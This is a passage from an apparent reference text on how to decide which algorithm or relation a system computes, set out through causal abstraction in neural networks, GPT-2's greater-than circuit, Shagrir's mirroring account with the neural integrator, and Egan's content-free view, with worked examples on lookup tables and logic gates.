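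4. Adjust the rotation by gradient descent to reduce the disagreement, leaving the network's own weights alone, and repeat.

*Interpretability at Scale* (2023) extends the method to learn the number of dimensions as well, and applies it to the language model Alpaca.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained a network on hierarchical equality until it made no mistakes. With a learned rotation, the network reached 100% interchange-intervention accuracy for the algorithm that first checks whether the two items in each pair are equal and then compares the results. Geiger, Harding and Icard say the rotation was essential because no direct grouping of the network's units had yielded an abstraction.

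Their second task shows how a perfect score can mislead. A language model received two sentences that differed in one word and had to classify whether the first entailed the second, as "dog" entails "mammal". The search again found a part with 100% accuracy, this time for a variable recording whether one word entails the other. But that part could be split into two smaller parts, each representing one of the words. The model could compute the relation from these words, so inserting both words has the same effect on the answer as inserting the relation itself. The corresponding parts of the equality network could not be split this way, which is much better evidence that the network had already computed whether each pair matched.

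### Which translations to allow

A rotation is one kind of translation, a one-to-one redescription of a network's state in new variables. Geiger, Harding and Icard define a system as implementing an algorithm if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of some allowed translation of the system. They call this relation abstraction under translation. It holds between two causal models, so anyone who applies it to a brain or a chip must first describe that object as a causal model.

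The answer depends on the allowed class. Geiger, Harding and Icard illustrate this with a circuit that solves hierarchical equality by a shortcut:

D1 = 1 if A1 = A2, otherwise 0

D2 = 1 if the pairs are alike in the same way, otherwise 0, worked out from all four inputs in a single step

C = D2

No variable in this circuit records whether the second pair matches, and D1 has no effect on the output. Yet we can recover both intermediate steps of the original algorithm from D1 and D2. B1 equals D1, and B2 is 1 exactly when D1 and D2 are equal. This translation is one-to-one, so if the allowed class includes it, the shortcut circuit implements the three-step algorithm. But the corresponding interventions are odd. To set B1 to 1, a researcher has to fix D1 at 1 and rewrite the rule for D2 so that it checks only whether A3 equals A4.

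If we allow only linear maps of D1 and D2, such as rotations, the shortcut circuit no longer qualifies. Under a linear map, a swap would make C the sum of one amount from the source and one from the base. Take two sources, one whose first pair matches and one whose first pair doesn't, and two bases that differ in the same way in their second pair. The algorithm requires C to be 1 for the two combinations where both pairs match or neither does, and 0 for the other two, so the totals should be 2 and 0. But each total adds up the same four amounts, so the two totals must be equal.

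Geiger, Harding and Icard accept any class of translations as sufficient for implementing an algorithm in a minimal sense. A researcher can use even a strange translation to work out how to make the system behave as the algorithm would under every intervention. They acknowledge that many people would deny that the shortcut circuit follows the three-step algorithm, and trace this intuition to what makes a good explanation. But with no limit on translations, the 2025 theorem about unrestricted mappings applies, and nobody can use the definition to find out which procedure a network follows.

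Most interpretability research allows only linear maps. Geiger, Harding and Icard know of no case in which a pretrained large language model stores one of an algorithm's variables non-linearly, but they cite small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences, that do. These networks represent a symbol by the direction of an activation vector and the symbol's position in the sequence by the vector's magnitude. A search restricted to linear maps could therefore miss a step that a network takes.

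### Agreement at every step

Interchange-intervention accuracy compares only final answers, even though the intervention takes place inside the network. In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025) object that this leaves the intermediate values unchecked. Suppose a network stores 1/x where the proposed algorithm stores x. If x is always positive, each value determines the other, so swapping either has the same effect on the answer. The algorithm gets a perfect score although it misdescribes the stored value.

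Their alternative borrows from abstract interpretation, a method for analysing computer programs. The researcher writes the explanation as a program and cuts both network and program into the same number of consecutive components. A function α reads the network's activations as the program's symbols, and a function γ writes symbols back as activations. Let sᵢ be the network's state after component i in an ordinary run, tᵢ the program's state at the same point in its own run, and pᵢ the program's i-th component. The explanation has to satisfy four axioms at every i:

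1. Prefix equivalence: α(sᵢ) = tᵢ. The program, run from the start, reaches the state that α reads off the network.
2. Component equivalence: α(sᵢ) = pᵢ(α(sᵢ₋₁)). Starting from the network's actual previous state, one component of the program gives the right next state.
3. Prefix replaceability: if the network continues from γ(tᵢ), it gives its usual output.
4. Component replaceability: if the network continues from γ(pᵢ(α(sᵢ₋₁))), it gives its usual output.

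Each axiom must hold with probability at least 1 − ε on a randomly drawn input, so ε is the tolerated error rate. The second and fourth axioms test one component at a time, while the first and third also catch errors that build up along the chain. Palumbo and colleagues suggest two further, informal axioms for future work. The stricter one requires that translating the program back into a network give exactly the original network, weights included, and the weaker one requires only a network with the same architecture.

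They tried the four axioms on a transformer that solves a logic puzzle called 2-SAT. The task is to determine whether any assignment of true and false to the variables makes a formula such as "(x0 or x1) and (x1 or not x2)" true. The formulas had ten clauses and up to five variables. The two-layer network was right on 99.76% of test cases.

The first layer seems to parse the formula by gathering the two terms of each clause at one position. Palumbo and colleagues read clauses off its activations and recovered the right ones for every test formula, ignoring the order of terms within a clause. In the second layer, 34 MLP neurons perform nearly all of the computation. Five variables allow only 32 assignments, and each neuron becomes active for formulas that certain assignments make true. One strongly active neuron is enough for the network to answer "satisfiable". The network therefore appears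 to solve the problem by brute force, trying all the assignments.

They compared two descriptions of these neurons. In the simple one, each neuron has a list of assignments and is active if any of them makes the formula true. The other uses decision trees, in which an assignment that makes the formula true can also reduce a neuron's activity. The figures below are upper 95% confidence limits on the error rate.

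| Error | Simple lists | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| The predicted on/off states of the 34 neurons differ from the real ones (axioms 1 and 2) | 30.9% | 18.2% |
| The output changes when predicted states replace the real ones (axioms 3 and 4) | 0.29% | 1.28% |

A researcher who compared only outputs would choose the simple lists, which describe the neurons' behavior much less accurately. Neither description is very accurate, though, and the axioms don't specify how large an error is acceptable. The low error rates in the second row also depend on γ. Palumbo and colleagues had to set each active neuron to 2, although they counted any activation above 0.5 as active. Without this boost, replacing the real states with those given by the decision trees changed the output for about a quarter of formulas. The strength of a neuron's activity apparently affects the network's output, and an on/off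 description leaves it out.

Whether a network satisfies the axioms still depends on the choice of the translations α and γ. If α and γ must be linear, the axioms can distinguish a network that stores 1/x from one that stores x, because no linear function turns 1/x into x for more than two values. If α and γ can be any functions, the axioms can't distinguish the two networks. The result also depends on how finely α separates states. In a network that adds numbers modulo 113, one intermediate step matched its published description perfectly when Palumbo and colleagues treated states with the same later effects as equal. When they instead rounded the values to one decimal place, the error rate was 100%.

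### Telling a table from a procedure

A network could also solve hierarchical equality with a lookup table. It would have sixteen hidden units, one for each possible input, and each unit would be 1 for its own input and 0 for all others. The output would be the sum of the units for inputs whose correct answer is yes. This network has the same input-output map as the hand-made one, so comparing their ordinary outputs cannot distinguish them.

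An interchange intervention can distinguish the lookup table from the three-step algorithm. Suppose the base and source are again (1, 0, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 1, 0), and a researcher picks any set of hidden units to stand for "the first pair matches". After the swap, only the units for the base and the source can be on, and both give the output no, whereas the algorithm requires a yes. Rotating the sixteen units first doesn't make the table pass, because the output is still a sum of one amount from the source and one from the base, as in the shortcut circuit. A non-linear translation could make it pass, but the translation would have to specify which of the sixteen inputs have a matching first pair. The comparison would then be in the translation, which the researcher supplies, and not in the network.

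Swaps can also distinguish between two procedures. To illustrate how abstraction discards detail, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues use a network that outputs the larger of two positive numbers by computing

(|x1 − x2| + x1 + x2) / 2

They present the network as implementing an algorithm that checks which number is larger and then outputs that number. The network and the algorithm agree on every input, but their outputs can differ after a swap. Suppose the base input is 1 and 2, the source input is 5 and 2, and the units that compute the difference are given their values from the source. The difference becomes 3, so the network outputs (3 + 1 + 2)/2 = 3. In the algorithm, the same swap sets the check to "the first is larger", so the output is 1. This alignment therefore fails by their own definition, because the network uses the size of the difference while the algorithm uses only its direction.

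In GPT-2's greater-than circuit, swapping in a different start year would not show whether the MLPs compare numbers or look them up in a table, because switching to another row of the table could produce the same probabilities as comparing against a new threshold. To tell the two apart, a researcher would have to name a step that the comparison includes and the table lacks, such as checking the tens digit before the units digit. They would then need to find a part of the MLPs where swapping the result of that step changes the favoured years as it would in the algorithm. Hanna and colleagues did not run such a test.

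## The view that the map must mirror relations among represented things

Suppose someone ran such a test on GPT-2 and found that the MLPs do compare each candidate ending with the start year, first by tens and then by units. That would support the procedure claim, but it would not show that the circuit computes "later than", because comparing two-digit numbers takes the same steps whether the numbers are years or prices. This difference matters on the account Shagrir (2022) defends in *The Nature of Physical Computation*, which holds that a physical system computes only if its inputs and outputs represent things and its input-output map has the same form as some relation among those things.

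Shagrir developed the account mainly with brains in mind. In an earlier talk, *The brain as a model of the world*, Shagrir (2014) suggested that when neuroscientists call a process a computation, they just mean that it models another domain, often the surrounding world. On this view, modelling is part of what makes something a computation, regardless of whether people use it to model anything, as they do when they simulate the weather on a computer.

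### Mirroring, modelling and computing

A family tree is a simple model. A double arrow between two names stands for marriage. The arrow is nothing like a marriage, but both relations are symmetrical, so if they hold in one direction, they also hold in the other. Because the lines preserve relations in the family, a reader can work out from the tree alone whether John is Mo's grandfather.

Shagrir asks less of a computing system than this. Only its inputs and outputs have to preserve a relation. Let g be the system's physical input-output function, which takes an input state x to an output state y. Let R be a relation in the target domain, and let x′ and y′ be the things in that domain that a mapping assigns to x and y. The system mirrors R if

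g(x) = y if and only if R relates x′ to y′

The target domain can be almost anything, including the system's surroundings, a distant place, the past or future, an imaginary situation, or another part of the same system. The system can also be a component of a larger one, receiving inputs from other components and sending outputs to them, so a circuit inside a network qualifies.

Mirroring a domain is not enough to represent it. A system that mirrors one domain also mirrors every other domain with the same structure. Isomorphism is also symmetric. If brain signals are isomorphic to eye movements, then eye movements are isomorphic to brain signals, yet nobody thinks the eyes represent the brain. Shagrir therefore defines modelling as mirroring plus representing, so x must also represent x′, and y must represent y′. He does not try to explain what makes a state represent something, and he allows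 that the answer may vary between kinds of computing system.

Computing also requires implementing. On the full definition, a physical system computes just in case it meets three conditions:

1. **Mirroring:** its input-output function g preserves a relation R in a target domain, so that g and R share a formal relation f.
2. **Implementing:** the process that leads from input to output implements an abstract structure, such as an automaton or a network, whose input-output function is f.
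3. **Representing:** the inputs and outputs represent the things that R relates.

The first two conditions must involve the same function f. A physical system implements something abstract, but it can model ordinary physical things. The steps of the algorithm it implements need no counterparts in the target domain, as long as the overall function has one.

When people say what a system computes, they may be naming either f, the mathematical function, or R, the relation among the represented things. Shagrir observes that they usually name f. For example, "this circuit computes greater-than" names f, while "this circuit computes later than" names R.

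### The neural integrator

Shagrir's main example is the neural integrator, a group of cells in the brainstem that helps control the eyes. When a person's head turns, a reflex turns the eyes the other way at the same speed, which keeps the view steady. Organs in the inner ear signal the head's velocity, but the eye muscles need signals for the eyes' position as well as their velocity. The neural integrator receives signals that encode eye velocity and produces signals that encode eye position. The neuroscientist David Robinson inferred in 1968 that such a network must exist, because cells early in the pathway fire in proportion to head velocity, while later cells fire in proportion to eye position. He later proposed that the same network serves several kinds of eye movement, including quick jumps of gaze and the smooth tracking of a moving object.

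An eye's position follows from its velocity by integration:

position now = starting position + ∫ velocity dt

An eye that moves at 20 degrees per second for half a second ends up 10 degrees from where it started. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the input cells fire 2 extra spikes per second for each degree per second of velocity, and the output cells fire 3 extra spikes per second for each degree of position. The input cells then fire 40 extra spikes per second for half a second, which integrates to 20. If the network multiplies this by 1.5, the output rises by 30 spikes per second, which encodes 10 degrees. The network mirrors the eye's movement in that integration describes both the step from input to output and the step from velocity to position, even though firing rates and eyes have little in common physically.

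The table sets this beside the greater-than circuit, on the assumption that the relation claim is true.

| | Neural integrator | Greater-than circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Target domain | the eyes | years in one century AD |
| The input represents | eye velocity | the start year |
| The output represents | eye position | the possible end years |
| R | the position that results from a velocity | "is later than" |
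| f | integration | "is greater than" |

The circuit doesn't quite fit the mirroring condition, because the condition assumes that R relates each x′ to exactly one y′, and every year from 1733 to 1799 is later than 1732. We can fix this by letting y be the whole set of endings that the circuit favours, and letting R pair each year with the set of all later years in its century. GPT-2 gives every ending some probability, so we also have to decide how much probability an ending needs to count as favoured.

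### When internal states mirror too

The eyes also have to stay still between movements. People can hold their gaze at an arbitrary position for dozens of seconds in complete darkness, so the brain must remember the position without sight. Neuroscientists think the neural integrator itself stores this memory. While the eyes are still, its pattern of activity is constant, and each eye position has its own pattern.

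Modellers describe the memory as an attractor network, a network whose activity settles into stable patterns. In a typical attractor network these patterns are separate, which doesn't suit a quantity that varies continuously. Sebastian Seung and others therefore proposed a line attractor, in which the stable patterns form an unbroken line. A velocity signal pushes the network away from its current point, and the network settles at a new point on the line, which encodes the new eye position.

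A simple linear version shows how one network can both integrate and remember. Let a be the amount of activity along the line, v the velocity signal, τ the time over which a cell's activity would fade without support, and λ the strength with which the network feeds a back to itself:

τ · da/dt = (λ − 1) · a + v

If λ is exactly 1, the first term on the right disappears. The activity then integrates v over time and holds its value when v is zero, which gives the network a memory. In all other directions the feedback is weaker than 1, so the activity dies away and the network returns to the line. A small error in λ makes the memory leak. If λ is 0.99 and τ is a tenth of a second, an eye held 10 degrees off centre starts to drift back at 1 degree per second. People's eyes drift in the dark, usually by less than a degree per second.

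The internal states of this network also mirror the target. The distance between two points on the line corresponds to the distance between the eye positions they encode. Shagrir compares the network's states to a map that the motor system uses to move the eyes or hold them still. He does not require the internal states of every computing system to mirror its target, though, because it is enough that the input-output function does.

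The numerical ordering of start years in GPT-2's activations looks similar, but it is weak evidence that the circuit uses an internal model of the century, because GPT-2 may make little use of the ordering. The motor neurons, by contrast, do use the integrator's states.

### One table, two relations

A toy example, devised for this reference, shows why the account needs the representing condition. A device takes two tokens from A, B, C and D and returns a third, according to this table:

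| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | A | B | C | D |
| **B** | B | C | D | A |
| **C** | C | D | A | B |
| **D** | D | A | B | C |

If A, B, C and D stand for 0, 1, 2 and 3, the device performs addition modulo 4, meaning it adds the two numbers and keeps the remainder after division by 4. For example, B and D give A, because 1 + 3 = 4, which leaves a remainder of 0.

The same tokens can also be read as 1, 2, 4 and 3, and the device then performs multiplication modulo 5. B with D still gives A, which matches 2 × 3 = 6, since 6 leaves 1 after division by 5. All sixteen entries are correct on both readings because each number in the second reading is 2 raised to the power of its counterpart in the first, modulo 5: 2⁰ = 1, 2¹ = 2, 2² = 4, and 2³ = 8, which leaves 3. Multiplying powers of 2 adds their exponents, and since 2⁴ = 16 leaves 1, the exponents start again from 0 after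 3.

A researcher who has observed every possible input will therefore find that two different relations fit the data perfectly. Looking inside the device doesn't settle which one it computes, because any algorithm for addition modulo 4 becomes an algorithm for multiplication modulo 5 if we relabel its values, and both versions pass the same interchange interventions. On Shagrir's account, the device adds if its tokens represent 0, 1, 2 and 3, and multiplies if they represent 1, 2, 4 and 3. It computes how far two successive turns move a valve if the tokens represent quarter turns of the valve, and it does not compute at all if they represent nothing.

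Mirroring still rules out some readings. There are 24 ways to assign the numbers 0 to 3 to the four tokens, and only two of them turn the table into addition modulo 4. If B were 2 and C were 1, the entry for B with B would mean that 2 + 2 = 1. The other successful assignment swaps the numbers for B and D, so B is 3 and D is 1. A researcher could therefore be right that the device adds but wrong about which token stands for 1.

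Shagrir's *On Egan's Conception of Computation* distinguishes two choices that a physical device can leave open: how to group its physical states into tokens, and which mathematical values to assign to those tokens. Philosophers usually illustrate the second with an electronic gate that can be read as computing either AND or OR. Shagrir holds that what the states represent in the particular case, such as pressure on a robot arm, determines both choices.

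### Discovering and explaining a computation

Mirroring is also useful in research. *The Brain as an Input–Output Model of the World* (2018) distinguishes between using it to discover which function a system computes and using it to explain why that function suits the system's task.

Robinson's inference is an example of discovery. Recordings showed that one set of cells encodes velocity and another encodes position, and position is the integral of velocity, so he concluded that a network between them integrates. Shagrir points out that this follows only with the added premise that the network's function mirrors the relation between velocity and position. Researchers often rely on this premise without stating it. Shagrir discusses an example from a 2004 review by Etienne and Jeffery of how animals find their way home without landmarks by keeping track of their own movements. Etienne and Jeffery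 describe how the inner ear and brain convert signals for angular acceleration into signals for angular velocity, and then into a measure of the angle turned. They assume that each conversion is an integration, as it is in physics.

The premise is a good source of hypotheses, since it is usually easier to find out how velocity relates to position than how a network of neurons behaves. But if researchers infer a function by assuming mirroring, they can't then use that function as evidence of mirroring. They have to examine the network separately, as neuroscientists later did with the integrator. The same caution applies to GPT-2, where someone might see that the model takes a start year and produces plausible end years, and infer that the circuit must compute "later than". The BC prompt shows that this inference can be wrong.

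Researchers can also start with the function a network computes and then look for the relation it mirrors. In 1988, David Zipser and Richard Andersen trained a small artificial network to compute a target's position relative to the head from its position on the retina and the orientation of the eyes. The network's hidden units came to behave much like cells in the parietal cortex of monkeys, which combine the two signals by multiplication. Later analysis connected this multiplication to one among the represented quantities themselves. Interpretability researchers are well placed to work this way because they can run a network on as many inputs as they like before deciding what its function mirrors.

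The explanatory role begins with a question that a description of the mechanism leaves open. Such a description tells us how the neural integrator turns one firing rate into another, but not why the result encodes eye position. If we moved the same network to a world where position depended on velocity in some other way, it would still integrate, but its output would no longer encode position. Shagrir's explanation has four premises:

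1. The input represents eye velocity.
2. The function g turns this input into this output.
3. g models a relation R, so R relates what the input represents to what the output represents.
4. R is the relation between the eye's velocity and its position.

It follows that the output represents eye position. The argument assumes that R relates each velocity to only one position, which is true if the input includes the full history of the velocity and we know where the eye started. It also assumes, in the third premise, that the output represents something. It can therefore explain why an output has one content rather than another, but it can't show that a state has any content.

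According to the explanation, the network's output would not have encoded position if the network had computed exponentiation instead of integration, or if it had still integrated but position had been related to velocity by exponentiation. Shagrir acknowledges the objection that the second case is physically or even mathematically impossible, but points to theories of vision in which the mirrored relation could easily have been different. For the greater-than circuit, the relation does differ between years AD and years BC.

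### Too many things to mirror

The four-token device mirrors two arithmetical relations and the turning of a valve. GPT-2's greater-than map mirrors "is later than" among years AD, "costs more than" among prices and "is heavier than" among weights. We can also contrive a relation for any function g to mirror, by assigning any objects we like to its inputs and outputs and defining R as the set of resulting pairs. Nothing limits which relation we pick in the outside world, just as nothing limited how we could label the states of Putnam's rock, which is why the rock implemented every automaton.

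Shagrir considers restricting the allowed mappings, but instead requires the mirrored relation and the implemented function to have the same form. This doesn't exclude the contrived relations, because we built each of them to have the form of g. The account therefore has to rely almost entirely on the representing condition to exclude unwanted cases. That condition excludes hurricanes and stomachs, because their states don't represent anything. Shagrir accepts that any physical system could compute something if people assigned suitable contents to its states, but it doesn't compute anything until they do.

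This reply makes the cash-register defence of the relation claim clearer. The greater-than circuit could compute "later than" on the war prompts and "costs more than" on the price prompts if its states represent years in one case and prices in the other. If the states that reach the MLPs represent only numbers in both cases, it computes "greater than" among numbers, and talk of years describes how people use the result. Measuring the input-output map more precisely would not help us decide which is the case.

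It also matters where the states' contents come from. Shagrir thinks that the contents of states in laptops and phones may depend on the people who design and use them, while those of brain states may be independent of anyone's interpretation. Colombo, in a 2023 review of *The Nature of Physical Computation*, finds the resulting account not obviously objective, but certainly not subjective. He notes that brains are Shagrir's only example of systems whose computational properties are all objective, and that whether brains compute is still disputed. GPT-2 is hard to classify because engineers built it but training produced its internal states. If readers' interpretation of the words is enough to give those states content, the relation claim is easy to satisfy and tells us little about the network. If the states need content of their own, researchers need a test for it.

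Curtis-Trudel avoids this question by making the identity of a computation relative to a labelling scheme. A system has a unique computational identity under each scheme, and different schemes can give it different ones. On this view, the four-token device adds under one scheme and multiplies under the other, and there is no further fact about which it really does. This works well for many purposes, as long as people state their labels. But a labelling scheme that the researcher chose doesn't settle whether GPT-2 itself treats its inputs as years.

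### Lookup tables

A stored table can mirror a relation as well as a procedure can. Shagrir discusses an addition table for children, in which a mechanism connects the squares labelled 3 and 4 to a square labelled 7. He argues that the mechanism does not compute addition, even if it mirrors it. The table has one square for 3 + 4 and another for 4 + 3. Someone could change the label on the second from 7 to 8 without altering the mechanism, yet addition gives the same result in either order. Similarly, an old-fashioned film projector does not compute the relations among the scenes it shows. It shows frames in whatever order they come, so its inner process is the same even when those relations are completely different.

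Shagrir thinks his argument applies to many other lookup tables, but the argument depends on the two sevens being separate squares. Suppose the four-token device has sixteen stored rows, each of which switches on one of four lamps. B with C and C with B both switch on lamp D, so relabelling one result also relabels the other. The device's input-output function is addition modulo 4, which is all the implementing condition requires. GPT-2 shares its outputs in the same way, because "45" is the same token whichever start year makes it more likely. Even if the circuit were a table with 97 rows, it could still compute "later than" by Shagrir's definition, provided its states represented years.

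Some people will take this as a reason to reject the definition. Shagrir can answer that the definition concerns which relation a system computes, and that a claim about the procedure needs further evidence. Anyone who thinks that a table never computes addition could require the internal states to mirror the target too, as in the line attractor. A wheel with four stops would meet this requirement. B turns it one stop, C two and D three, and the distance between stops corresponds to the difference between numbers. The sixteen-row table has no states with this structure. Experiments can sometimes tell such systems apart. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) describes two systems that compute the same function and can be distinguished by one internal recording, but not by their behaviour at the time of response.

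### Approximation and error

The mirroring condition uses "if and only if", so any error violates it. A neural integrator leaks, and GPT-2 gives some probability to impossible end years, so neither mirrors its target exactly. Shagrir allows for approximation and idealisation, and says that a similarity weaker than a perfect one-to-one match may be enough, but he does not say how close the match has to be.

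Rumana, in *Explaining Mechanism-Task Fit in Neuroscience*, thinks the view has a deeper problem than a missing threshold. The dispute is about Marr's theory of edge detection, in which the early visual system blurs the retinal image slightly and finds the points where the second derivative of brightness crosses zero, which is where brightness changes most sharply. Shagrir explains that this works because light reflected from a scene also changes sharply at the boundaries of objects, so the same mathematics describes the visual process and the scene. Rumana replies that the match is poor in the actual world. The method misses rounded edges, where brightness changes gradually, and responds to glare where there is no edge. Finding zero-crossings is one imperfect way to find edges, and it is a mistake to describe the task itself that way, because other methods find edges without using zero-crossings.

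Rumana also considers a weaker version of this view, that some structure-preserving mapping between the mechanism and the task is enough. Rumana rejects it because such a mapping depends only on which items are paired. In the four-token device, for example, the same pairings fit both addition and multiplication.

Rumana's alternative is that a mechanism suits a task because it satisfies the constraints on performing that task better than chance. The example is a barn owl that turns to face a loudspeaker in the dark. The sound reaches one ear before the other, and the direction follows from the delay:

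angle in degrees = 0.38 × delay in microseconds − 0.54

A delay of 80 microseconds means the loudspeaker is about 30 degrees to one side, and owls usually turn to within a degree or two of the right direction. Rumana counts ten working parts in the owl's mechanism, although a machine with two microphones and two motors would need only two parts. The proposed explanation for the extra parts is that part of the owl's brain requires the direction in a compact code, carried by a small cluster of neurons, and that the nervous system can convert signals into and out of this code only gradually. Rumana calls this explanation speculative, but uses it to show that features of a mechanism can explain its success without sharing a mathematical description with the task.

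This account handles imperfect performance better, because it is meant to explain a given rate of success. But it doesn't determine which relation a circuit computes. A lookup table and a comparison procedure could both satisfy the constraints on finishing sentences about wars, and so could a circuit that represents years and one that represents only numbers. Rumana's proposal is a rival to Shagrir's explanation of why a mechanism succeeds, but it doesn't replace his definition of computing. Shagrir also agrees that several functions may suit the same task. He thinks that considerations such as efficiency explain why a system computes one of them rather than another.

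Neither author offers a way to tell a faulty computation of one relation from a perfect computation of another, and Shagrir leaves miscomputation aside. Suppose the four-token device returns B for D with D, where the table has C. It matches addition modulo 4 on fifteen of the sixteen entries, but it matches a slightly different relation, defined by its actual outputs, on all sixteen. If we tolerate one error in sixteen, we can say that the device adds, but the other relation still fits better. To call the odd entry an error, we need a standard for what the device should do. For a pocket calculator, that standard comes from the designer's intentions, and for a brain, perhaps from evolution. For a language model, the training objective is an obvious candidate, but it only rewards the model for predicting text.

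### Text or world

The neural integrator's target domain is fairly clear, because its output helps to move the eyes. The target domain of GPT-2's greater-than circuit is less clear, because GPT-2 receives text and produces probabilities for more text. The circuit might mirror a relation among years or a relation among written numerals, such as one often coming after another in sentences of this form. Shagrir's notion of a target domain is broad enough to include either.

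The war prompts can't separate these possibilities, because people who write about wars mostly put the later year second. The BC prompt can't either. Writers use smaller numbers for later years BC, so the circuit's answer fits neither the years nor how people write about them. We would need cases in which text is systematically wrong about the world. Suppose most books give the same false date for a battle. A network that completes a sentence with that date mirrors the books better than it mirrors history. But this would not prove that its states represent only text, since a person who had read the same books would also give the false date and still be thinking about the battle.

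One reply is to accept text as the target domain. Circuits that help predict text are then likely to mirror something in it, and a researcher can check the match against a collection of documents. The drawback is that "later than" would become a claim about numerals and sentences instead of years. Another reply is that "1732" already refers to a year in ordinary English, so a relation among such tokens is indirectly a relation among years. This is plausible for the words at the network's input and output. But the inputs to the MLPs are activations, which have no established meaning in English, so showing that they represent years requires further evidence.

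*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) warns against assuming that mechanisms inside a model reflect mechanisms in an external scientific domain. It recommends using the model's mechanisms to generate hypotheses, which researchers must then test in that domain. The warning applies to mirroring because a claim that g mirrors R depends on facts about both the network and the target. The order of the years 1732 and 1745 is already known, but if a model is trained on protein data, the relation among the proteins may be what scientists are trying to discover. Finding a neat function inside the model would not show that the proteins obey that function.

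## The view that the mechanism fixes the computation without content

Nobody has shown that the activations reaching GPT-2's MLPs represent years. Several philosophers think researchers can say what the MLPs compute without settling that question. They would say that a pocket calculator adds because of what happens inside it, whether its user is counting apples or euros, or pressing keys at random. These philosophers accept that the states of brains and computers often represent things, but deny that this content helps determine which computation a system performs.

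### A function and a gloss

One influential version comes from Egan (2017), in *Function-Theoretic Explanation and the Search for Neural Mechanisms*. Cognitive scientists, she observes, often explain an ability by proposing that part of the brain computes a mathematical function they already understand. To explain how people reach for things, for example, Reza Shadmehr and Steven Wise proposed that the brain subtracts vectors:

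required movement = position of the object − position of the hand

If the hand is at (10, 20) and a cup is at (40, 25), in centimetres, the hand has to move by (30, 5). The subtraction is not specific to hands or cups, and a ship's computer could use it to plot a course. Egan thinks mathematical explanations like this one get much of their force from that generality. Mathematicians understand these functions independently of brains, so a theorist who knows which function a system computes can predict its outputs for untested inputs.

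On Egan's account, a system computes addition only if some mapping from its physical states to numbers fits its causal behaviour. Entering the state mapped to n and then the state mapped to m must cause the system to enter the state mapped to n + m. This requirement resembles the simple mapping account, which even Putnam's rock satisfies, but Richmond's *How Computation Explains* reports from correspondence with Egan that she regards such mappings only as necessary for a computational explanation to succeed.

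Shimon Ullman proposed that the visual system works out the shape of a moving object from three views of four points on it, by computing the one rigid shape that fits all three views. This works only because most objects in our world keep their shape as they move. Egan's full explanation of the ability therefore includes facts about the surroundings as well as the function. Those facts explain why computing the function is useful, but the function would be the same even if objects changed shape as they moved.

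Egan calls descriptions of what the states represent a gloss. According to *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, which argues against her, she holds that scientists choose contents for practical reasons. Many things vary along with a given brain state, and scientists name the one that best suits their purposes, such as "face" for a state in a region that responds to faces. Egan still thinks content is useful, because describing the subtraction in terms of hands and cups shows how the brain's mathematics helps a person pick up a cup.

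On Egan's account, the greater-than circuit computes "greater than" on two-digit numbers whether the prompt is about wars, prices or years BC. It still computes this correctly when it gives wrong answers for years BC. Someone who says that the circuit computes "later than" on one prompt and "costs more than" on another needs several descriptions, whereas Egan needs only one.

She also thinks the mathematical description lets us speak of mistakes, which a purely physical description does not. If a drunk person's hand overshoots the cup, we can say the brain miscalculated the difference. To say this, we need to know how the system works in normal conditions. Alcohol can disrupt those conditions for a brain, as water can for a calculator. This standard does not cover a trained network that always gives the same wrong answer to one sum, because nothing has disrupted the network's normal conditions.

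### Computation as mechanism

Mechanists explain what a system does by describing its parts, what they do and how they fit together. Some, such as David Kaplan, hold that a mathematical model explains a phenomenon only to the extent that its variables correspond to components or activities of the mechanism. Egan offers the neural integrator as a counterexample. Its output, the position of the eyes, corresponds to the activity of the whole network rather than to any of the network's components. She concludes that describing a system as an integrator can be explanatory even without such a correspondence.

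On content, though, the leading mechanists side with Egan. Gualtiero Piccinini holds that a computing mechanism has the function of transforming its inputs according to a rule, and that its function may depend on what the mechanism is connected to. He compares it to a plant, which absorbs many kinds of radiation but uses only certain frequencies for photosynthesis. Someone who didn't know this couldn't tell which of the plant's responses to radiation matter. But Piccinini thinks the relevant properties don't extend far beyond the mechanism. For a nervous system, they reach only as far as "sensory receptors and muscle fibers" (quoted in Harbecke and Shagrir, 2019, *The Role of the Environment in Computational Explanations*), and for a computer, as far as devices like the keyboard.

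Joe Dewhurst and Dimitri Coelho Mollo both hold that what a device computes depends only on the device itself. For Dewhurst, the device's physical structure determines what it computes. That structure includes how many kinds of signal the device distinguishes, what processes them, and which outputs follow from which inputs. Coelho Mollo groups physical states together if the device responds to them in the same way, whatever it is made of, and identifies the computation with the pattern linking groups of inputs to groups of outputs. On his view, an electrical gate and a hydraulic one with the same pattern perform the same computation.

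### Gates with two readings

The main argument against these views uses logic gates, which take two inputs of 0 or 1 and return 0 or 1. An AND gate returns 1 if both inputs are 1, an OR gate if at least one is, and an XOR gate if exactly one is. Mark Sprevak's example is an electrical gate that outputs 5 volts if both inputs are 5 volts and 0 volts otherwise.

| Input voltages | Output voltage | If 5 V counts as 1 | If 0 V counts as 1 |
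|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5 | 5 | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| 5, 0 | 0 | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| 0, 5 | 0 | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |

This device is an AND gate if 5 volts counts as 1, and an OR gate if 0 volts counts as 1. As with the four-token device, two functions fit every possible observation.

In Sprevak's example, everyone agrees that there are two kinds of signal, and the only disagreement is about which to call 1. Shagrir goes further with a device that has three voltage levels: low (0–3 volts), medium (4–6) and high (7–10). Its two gates, P and Q, receive the same two inputs.

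| Inputs | Output of P | Output of Q |
|---|---|---|
| both high | high | medium |
| one high, the other medium or low | medium | high |
| both medium, or one medium and one low | medium | medium |
| both low | low | low |

To read these voltages as 0s and 1s, we have to decide where medium belongs.

| Inputs as digits | P if only high is 1 | Q if only high is 1 | P if medium and high are 1 | Q if medium and high are 1 |
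|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| one 1, one 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Type of gate | AND | XOR | OR | OR |

If only high voltages count as 1, the device adds two binary digits. Q gives the units digit and P gives the carry digit, so 1 and 1 produce 10, which is 2 in binary. If medium voltages also count as 1, the same device is a pair of OR gates, and 1 and 1 produce 11.

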